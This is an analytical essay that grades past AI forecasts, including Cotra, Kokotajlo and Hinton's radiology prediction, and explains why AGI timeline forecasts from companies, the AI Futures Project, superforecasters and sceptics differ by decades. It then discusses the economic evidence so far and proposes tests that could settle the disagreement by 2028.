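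She may have overcorrected. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, or around 40 hours. That is the top of her January range and well below her March guess. Going from 24 to 40 hours would take under three months at the doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues report, though METR changed its tasks in between.

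Cotra also made ten predictions about specific tasks, five she thought AI would probably manage in 2026 and five she thought it probably wouldn't. When she checked them in August, AI had already solved the hardest Olympiad problem and finished a Pokémon game, both of which she had expected by December. Nobody had seen it organise a child's birthday party from start to finish, and it was nowhere near organising a wedding. Overall, she thought milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. She warned that she had picked tasks that were easy to specify, which also tend to be easier for AI.

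### Kokotajlo's story of 2026

In August 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the scenario AI 2027, published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story about AI. He expected companies to build chatbots, teach them to reason by writing notes to themselves, and then combine them into systems that work on a task for a long time, which is roughly what happened. He also expected 2026 to be the year of the AI assistant.

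*Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" so far* (2025) grades 35 of his claims about 2022 to 2024. Its yearly figures add up to 19 right, nine partly right and seven wrong. He was less accurate about later years, with seven out of nine right for 2022 but seven out of 16 for 2024. One person graded the claims in about an hour, mostly by intuition, so the exact numbers don't mean much, but the record is still impressive for somebody writing before ChatGPT.

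The technical claims did better than the social ones. Kokotajlo told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that he had overestimated how fast companies would build chip factories and had basically missed on AI propaganda, which he had expected to help split the internet along political lines. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* notes that he also got some events right but misdated them. He predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in 2024 and that AI would first beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in 2022.

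Kokotajlo disputes that he generally overestimates what happens outside the laboratory. He had predicted that hundreds of millions of people would regularly talk to chatbots in 2026, and says the figure is already in the billions. He says he also slightly underestimated how far AI would spread when he predicted that it would add nothing to economic growth in 2026. But he admits some luck with the dates, and says that a full story is always much less likely to be true than a single claim.

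The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, cites Kokotajlo's story and the 2.3% Olympiad forecast as evidence that people who expect rapid progress have the better record on capabilities. Both are good examples, but people remember them because they were so striking. Nobody has collected and graded all the other stories people wrote about AI in 2021.

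The State of AI Report, an annual industry review, has a longer record that looks less impressive. It has graded 69 of its predictions from 2018 to 2025 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The report grades itself, but publishing the misses makes it more useful than a list of successes. It is hard to say whether a 48% hit rate is good, because bold predictions should fail more often than safe ones.

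### Hinton and the radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. The New Republic quotes him as saying it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that "it might be 10 years".

Ten years later, hospitals still compete for radiologists. Their average salary in the United States was $571,000 in 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026). CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* reports an official projection that employment in radiology will grow by 5% from 2024 to 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations. Joshua Gans, an economist who was in the room, separates Hinton's prediction that AI would take over diagnosis from his advice to stop training radiologists. Hinton was an expert on neural networks, but the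 advice also depended on many things outside that field.

The prediction had no resolution criteria, so it is hard to score. If "do better" means reading one kind of scan, Hinton was partly right, since AI-supported screening found more breast cancers in the Swedish trial. If it means doing the whole job, he was wrong, because radiologists also talk to other doctors, perform procedures and take legal responsibility for mistakes. Cheaper scans can also increase demand for their work. The New Republic's writer, a trainee doctor, knows people who chose other careers because of such predictions.

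### Deadlines that companies missed

Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026) reports that this hadn't happened by September. Amodei hadn't made clear whether he meant all the code in the world or only the code at companies like Anthropic, where AI has since come to write most of it. If he meant only those companies, he was right about the direction but too early. The Pentagon's Replicator programme had a more specific target, thousands of drones by August 2025, and clearly missed it.

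Anthropic also predicted that AI matching its description of powerful AI would arrive by early 2027, a deadline that has not quite passed. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a researcher had to write resolution criteria for the prediction before estimating its chance of coming true at around 6%. The researcher gave Anthropic some credit for naming a date but wished it had also predicted intermediate milestones.

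Enthusiasts outside the companies have overestimated capabilities too. *2025 in AI predictions* includes a forecast that AI would score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of academic questions, by the end of 2025. The best score it found was 37.2%. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of Aschenbrenner's eight main predictions as on track and four as still open. It rates his prediction that freely available models would fall far behind as clearly wrong.

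### Whether there is a pattern

These results suggest that forecasters underrate what AI will be able to do and promoters overrate what it will change, though the pattern is less clear when the results are sorted by subject.

| Forecast | Subject | How it compared with reality |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI test results | Much too low |
| Cotra, for 2025 | Benchmarks | Mostly too high |
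| Survey of 421 people, for 2025 | Benchmarks | About right |
| Cotra, January 2026 | Length of software tasks | Too low |
| Survey of 421 people, for 2025 | AI companies' revenue | Too low by almost half |
| Kokotajlo, 2021 | Number of chatbot users | Too low |
| Kokotajlo, 2021 | AI propaganda | Probably too high |
| Hinton, 2016 | AI's effect on radiologists' jobs | Much too high |

The first half of the pattern fits superforecasters well, but it doesn't fit people who follow AI closely, whose forecasts have been too high in some cases and too low in others. The second half rests on a few famous failures. Revenue and the number of users grew faster than even enthusiasts expected. This growth shows that people want AI, but not that it has made them healthier or richer. The large medical promises can't be scored yet because their deadlines haven't passed.

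A few dozen questions, many with the same underlying cause, are too few to settle this. The two groups also predicted different things. Superforecasters mostly answered questions about capability, while promoters mostly made claims about impact, so nobody knows how well superforecasters would have predicted what happened to radiologists' jobs. In July 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best AI systems now forecast about as well as superforecasters, so forecasts are becoming easier to produce. But more forecasts alone won't help much, because there are still few outcomes to check them against, and the tournament's next large group of questions resolves in 2030.

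A forecast's timing can also be wrong without hurting its score. In 2025 the median expert on the institute's panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. This happened in 2026, 14 years before the deadline, yet the forecast has a respectable Brier score of 0.16.

The record is a reason to raise the first probability in the cancer forecast, the chance that AI helps researchers find good enough treatments. But even if that step were certain, the forecast would rise only from about 5% to 7.5%. A forecaster who goes much higher has to believe that trials will be much faster and that nearly every patient will get the new treatments, and these forecasting records contain almost no evidence about either.

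## Why forecasts of AGI differ by decades

Few forecasts of AGI have come due, so forecasters can't learn from their mistakes as they can with benchmark scores. In 2026 their predicted dates ranged from the present to the middle of the century and beyond. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI both suggested in September that AGI was already here. Neither gave a definition, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect AI to be able to take over AI research in 2027. They write for the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario AI 2027. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports much later dates from a panel that the institute polls regularly.

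The table also includes two older figures from *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review that the research organisation RAND published in April 2026.

| Forecaster | When | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen Huang, Greg Brockman | September 2026 | AGI, undefined | Already here |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher: a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human ones without AI | Likely in 2027 |
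| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Top-expert AI: better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | November 2026 | "Minimal AGI" | 65% before 2028 |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | August 2026 | Human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities | Two to three years |
| Metaculus users | Early 2026 | AGI by the website's own, fairly lenient criteria | Median about 2033 |
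| Institute's superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AI that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2047, if it happens this century |
| Institute's experts | April–May 2026 | The same | Median 2050, if it happens this century |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | Median 2047 |

### Different milestones

Legg and the median expert could both be right, because they are forecasting different things. Legg's minimal AGI only has to do the kinds of thinking that people can typically do. The institute's panel was asked about a system that is much harder to achieve, one that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in *every* mainly non-physical occupation. It must also be on sale at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A system that beat nearly all lawyers and programmers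 but not a 90th-percentile air traffic controller wouldn't count. The panel's date is also the year in which most panellists agree that such a system exists, which could be well after a company builds it.

The wording of a question can change forecasts even when its meaning barely changes. In the 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task, but 2116, 69 years later, for machines being able to do every occupation. The two dates should be close, because an occupation is a collection of tasks. The researchers probably found it easier to imagine a machine doing tasks than replacing a surgeon. The RAND review attributes some of the gap to the time it takes to deploy a technology, but respondents were told to consider only whether automation was feasible, not whether anyone had adopted it.

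Whether a system passes a test can also depend on how people run it. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar game-like environments that a system has to explore without instructions. The AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it with the standard software and 99.9% with software that kept its reasoning from one step to the next. People who judge the complete product could say that it passed, even if those who judge the model alone disagree.

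The largest gap in the table, though, comes from disagreement about what will happen, not from different definitions. The AI Futures Project's top-expert AI has to beat the very best people, which is harder than beating the 90th percentile, yet the group expects it decades before the panel expects the easier milestone.

### Conditions and polling dates

The panel's median date of 2050 applies only if AGI arrives before 2100, a condition that news reports can easily omit. The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, so the overall chance by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. On the same condition, the experts gave a 25% chance of arrival by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, so the overall chances are about 20% and 60%. The overall chance reaches 50% in around 2057. These calculations are approximate because they combine medians from two separate questions. By comparison, the AI Futures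 Project gives top-expert AI a chance of at least 35% before 2028.

The AI Futures Project also makes its dates conditional on nobody substantially and deliberately slowing AI development, although the group is campaigning for such a slowdown. If governments agreed on a pause in 2027, that condition would not be met, so the forecast wouldn't be wrong.

The panel answered between April 20 and May 11, 2026, before AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis and before METR's report on Anthropic. It would probably give earlier dates now. Between surveys in 2022 and 2023, AI researchers moved their median date for machines beating people at every task from 2060 to 2047. If the panel had moved as quickly since May, its median would now be in the early 2040s, still more than a decade after 2027.

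Some of the panel's short-term forecasts already look too cautious. Its median expert expected the best model at the end of 2026 to complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80% success. METR measured 3.1 hours for an Anthropic model on May 8, before the survey closed. The experts expected eight-hour tasks by 2030. Going from 3.1 to eight hours takes about 1.4 doublings, or ten months even at METR's slower doubling time of seven months.

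The AI Futures Project's dates have swung in both directions:

- In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had.
- In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.
- In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, changed little. Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.
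- In November, all of the update's authors thought it would probably arrive in 2027.

A forecast date that moves by years within twelve months is less certain than any one update suggests, even though it is good practice to revise forecasts in response to evidence.

### Extending the trends

People who expect AGI soon mostly start from trends. By November 2026 the best models had a time horizon of about 40 hours. If AGI requires a horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours, the horizon has to double 5.6 more times. That would take until mid-2028 at METR's recent doubling time of 3.6 months, and until early 2030 at seven months. Even if AGI required a horizon of 100 working years, the dates would be mid-2030 and early 2034. To get from these trends to 2050, a forecaster has to assume that they slow down sharply or that they measure the wrong thing.

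Time horizons may well be the wrong measure. Lifland and colleagues acknowledged in August that nobody knows how long a time horizon AI would need to replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Naam put extrapolated task lengths at 33 to 41 times those inside OpenAI and Google, and calculates a ratio of over 110 for the original AI 2027 scenario.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates a much smaller gap, with horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies only two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks. For large software jobs that are easy to check, though, it estimates a horizon about 20 times METR's. Part of the disagreement arises because Naam compares the companies' data with an extrapolation, while Redwood compares it with METR's tasks.

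Even a 41-fold gap would put AI's performance on real work only 19 months behind its benchmark results at the recent pace, or about three years behind at the slower one, if the gap stayed the same. Naam thinks it is growing, while Redwood sees no sign of rapid growth. If Naam is right, performance on real work could fall further behind the benchmarks, and the trends would be of little use for predicting when AI can do whole jobs.

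### The research loop

The AI Futures Project's move to 2027 came mainly from METR's assessment of Anthropic, which the group took to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. The group then estimated the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research taste, a model's skill at choosing which experiments to run | July or September 2027 |
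| Extend the speed-up that AI company staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only the simulations that match the 1.7 figure | February 2027 |

These methods agree fairly well, but they aren't independent, because most of them rely on recent data from Anthropic. If Anthropic's acceleration turned out to be temporary, nearly all of them would be wrong.

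The full model runs many simulated futures with different assumptions, and even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November. The group kept the few simulations that had predicted it and used their dates. But such an unlikely result is also a reason to doubt the model. Someone who had been 90% sure that the model was sound, and who thought the result would have had a 40% chance if it wasn't, should be less than 50% sure after seeing the result. Lifland and colleagues looked for reasons why their model had been wrong, but reached no firm conclusion.

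Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that METR's report is evidence that AI is automating AI research, but contains no evidence on whether an excellent AI researcher could quickly build a system that is excellent at everything else. People who expect AGI late usually expect the delay here, because developers need data from other fields and that data takes time to collect. Tadepalli had largely endorsed METR's findings, but now also thinks that more computing power for experiments, as opposed to training, probably caused some of the acceleration.

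The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's views are closer to the AI Futures Project's. In *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026), he expects a superhuman AI researcher to lead quickly to AI that can do all office work. He puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and warns that some people treat superintelligence in 2027 as the default when it is only a possibility. He points out that small differences in how fast progress accelerates can change the outcome a lot.

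Tadepalli's objection is strong for medicine, where results come slowly, and weaker for accounting or law, where developers can pay experts for feedback. So within a year or two, a superhuman AI researcher could plausibly develop AI that can do much of office work but leaves some occupations untouched, which wouldn't count as AGI by the panel's definition.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the best-known case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society, but over decades. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start using the products, and organisations then change how they work. Each stage has its own pace, and faster invention doesn't necessarily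 speed up the others.

Electricity is the usual example. At first, factory owners replaced a large steam engine with a large electric motor and gained little, because the new motor still drove every machine through the same shafts and belts. They gained much more after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work. The RAND review puts the delay between adoption and productivity gains across American manufacturing at two to four decades.

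Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that readers won over by disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 might have misunderstood the thesis, which doesn't depend on AI progress stalling. By the same logic, AI's success in mathematics doesn't refute it. Because the thesis is compatible with nearly any benchmark score, people have to test it by looking at workplaces.

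Narayanan has since extended the argument to AI research, in response to a chart from Anthropic showing how much of its research work AI has automated. The highest level on the chart, full autonomy on a task, was still at 0%. He cites programming as a precedent. AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, but they still need engineers, new versions come out only moderately faster, and it is unclear whether the software has improved for users. He expects AI to take over whatever people can specify as a task, leaving them the work between tasks that is hard to write down. Researchers could also become more productive while science slows down, especially if they all use similar models and get similar ideas.

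These are good reasons to expect less from automation than the percentages suggest. But METR measured how fast Anthropic's models improved, not how much code its staff produced, so the speed-up it found is at least some evidence that automation has brought faster results in AI research. Models may also become able to do the work between tasks, since they have been getting better at deciding what to do next, though from a low level.

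Others reply that comparisons with electricity no longer apply. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and people could use it without rebuilding factories. A much more capable system could also help people adopt it by learning how an office works, fitting in with the office's old software and training staff. That would remove many practical obstacles, but it wouldn't remove the need for a hospital's approval or make a regulator trust the system sooner, and some of the occupations in the panel's definition have such requirements.

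The philosopher Dan Williams defends what he calls "responsible AI scepticism". He accepts that AI is improving rapidly and does not claim that deep learning is about to stall. But he doubts that AI will automate its own development, become superintelligent and transform the world within a few years. One of his reasons is that such extraordinary events are rare, so people should require very strong evidence before believing that one is about to happen.

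That is a sensible starting point, but how much it proves depends on which past cases are used for comparison. No past year has brought a change of this size, which suggests a tiny probability. But farming and industry each transformed human life, and the evidence for another such change is stronger now than in an ordinary year. Williams himself says that none of the arguments he knows is decisive. He thinks they count against the predicted speed and scale of change, not its direction, and that governments should take seriously the possibility that the enthusiasts are right.

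### Effects on the economy so far

If AI were already close to doing most office work, the effect might have started to appear in economic statistics. So far the clearest effect comes from building data centres. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that American investment in AI infrastructure will average about 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, or $10.3 trillion in total. That would be a larger share of GDP than the investment booms in canals, railways or electrification.

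Little of this spending raises American output. Using the Federal Reserve's large economic model, Furman (2026) estimates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* that data centre construction has raised GDP by only about 0.3%, mostly because companies import so much of the equipment. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $41 billion, roughly two thirds of which is for computing equipment. If all that equipment were imported, only about $14 billion would count towards American GDP. Rising share prices also made people richer and more willing to spend, which brought the estimated total effect to 0.6%. Furman notes that these estimates come from just one model.

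None of that 0.6% comes from AI making workers more productive. Furman thinks a small productivity gain is beginning to appear, but calls the signs "debatable and not large". *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve staff, reaches a similar conclusion. It finds that AI use is growing fast, but most firms use it lightly or not at all. Effects on jobs have been small and mixed. Productivity growth has picked up, but probably for reasons that predate generative AI.

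Studies of individual workers show larger effects, but these vary a great deal with the task. In a study of about 5,000 customer-support agents, Erik Brynjolfsson and his colleagues found that an AI assistant helped them solve 15% more problems per hour, with the biggest gains among beginners. In an experiment with 758 consultants, those using GPT-4 finished 12% more tasks, and did them faster and better, when the tasks suited the model. On a task chosen because GPT-4 was likely to get it wrong, they were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those working without it. The experienced programmers in METR's 2025 trial worked more slowly with AI. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers to official records and found no noticeable effect of chatbots on earnings or working hours up to 2024, although many workers said they were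 saving time.

A real gain for some workers can be hard to see in national figures. If AI made a fifth of the economy's work 15% more productive, total output would rise by about 3%. Spread over ten years, that is 0.3 percentage points a year, while American productivity growth often varies by a point from one year to the next. Companies also spend time and money on reorganising before they benefit, so measured productivity can dip before it rises, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve.

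This evidence counts against the claim that AI has already transformed the economy, but it is a weaker guide to the next few years. Most of the worker studies tested models from 2024 or earlier, and the Federal Reserve staff finished most of their analysis in June 2026. A superhuman AI researcher could also exist inside a company for months before anyone outside noticed. Still, models that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis have so far had only a small effect on productivity, so there is evidently a large gap between capability and economic impact. A forecaster who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on employment until 2045 don't necessarily disagree.

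### Weak methods and interested forecasters

The RAND review describes forecasting methods for AGI as immature. (Language models drafted most of the review, and people directed and checked it.) It notes that forecasters have tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years away no matter when they were asked, though the data behind this are limited. The Forecasting Research Institute's medians of 2047 and 2050 are 21 and 24 years away, which fits this pattern. They could still be right, but the fit suggests that some panellists may have picked a date that felt comfortably far away.

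Forecasting models based on computing power often assume that AGI needs about as much computation as a human brain, and estimates of that amount differ by factors of thousands or more. No outside group has systematically tested the most influential models. Forecasting websites need questions with clear answers, so they tend to use narrower, easier milestones that would arrive sooner.

The median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. A forecaster who expects to keep moving a date in the same direction should move it now, because a forecast should already account for expected news. Years of moves in one direction suggest that forecasters reacted too slowly or that each year brought surprises. Neither explanation shows that the next move will be in the same direction.

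Even experts in the same survey disagree widely. In a 2025 survey, a quarter of the experts gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, and another quarter gave it 30% or less. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that only about half of the variation in its forecasts came from disagreement between experts. The rest came from each expert's own uncertainty, so a wide range of dates would remain even if they all agreed.

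**Incentives.** People who believe AGI is near are more likely to work on it, so surveys of AI researchers probably lean towards early dates. Company leaders also need investors to believe them. But Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that these leaders had been only slightly too optimistic over the previous 18 months, while superforecasters had been much too pessimistic. The AI Futures Project wants governments to act quickly, and the sceptics Narayanan and Kapoor are turning their thesis into a book for 2027. These interests don't show that anyone is insincere, but they are a reason to judge forecasts more by their arguments than by the forecaster's confidence.

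Investment in AI doesn't independently confirm forecasts of AGI, because the companies spending the most are often the ones making the boldest predictions. Some people treat the spending as a forecast, reasoning that companies wouldn't risk trillions of dollars on something they didn't believe in. But a company may invest because it fears falling behind, even if it thinks AGI is unlikely. Investors also don't need AGI to make a profit. Just recovering $10.3 trillion over ten years would take about $1 trillion a year after running costs, which requires AI to be extremely useful but not to match people at everything.

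### What could settle it by the end of 2028

The two sides expect different things over the next two years, though most of them have not written their expectations down this precisely:

| What to watch | If AGI is near | If change is slow |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers at leading AI companies | Companies need very few people to keep up the pace | People still choose directions and check results, and companies keep hiring them |
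| Progress with a fixed amount of computing power | Keeps speeding up | Levels off as experiments and human decisions hold it back |
| Randomly chosen work inside companies | Models catch up with their benchmark scores | The gap stays or grows |
| New kinds of problem, at the next scale of training | Models handle them reliably | Models still fail on unfamiliar tasks |
| American productivity growth | Well above its long-run average of about 2% a year | Close to 2% |

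Productivity is the easiest of these to look up but the least useful for judging capability, because even a superhuman system might not raise it much if adoption were slow. Strong productivity growth would still count against Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the effects will take decades.

The first row is the best test of the AI Futures Project's forecast. Mowshowitz writes that it would be surprising, but not shocking, if nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher existed by the end of 2028. Suppose that means a 15% chance of no such system, and that someone who expects slow change puts that chance at 95%. If no such system existed by then, a person who began with equal confidence in both views should be only about 14% confident in the fast one. If the system did appear, confidence in the slow view of AI research should fall even further.

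To make this a fair test, forecasters need to agree now on what counts as a deliberate slowdown. They could agree, for example, that the forecast is void only if the leading companies halve the computing power they use for new models for at least six months. Without such an agreement, supporters of the 2027 date could blame any delay on a new safety rule or a short pause at one company.

Outsiders would also need data that companies keep private, such as how much research people still do and how fast models improve on a fixed budget. The RAND review suggests that companies share these records with regulators or an independent body. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic came close to this, but the public saw little of the evidence. Repeating a similar assessment every six months at several companies, with the same measures, would show whether the speed-up at Anthropic was the start of a trend.
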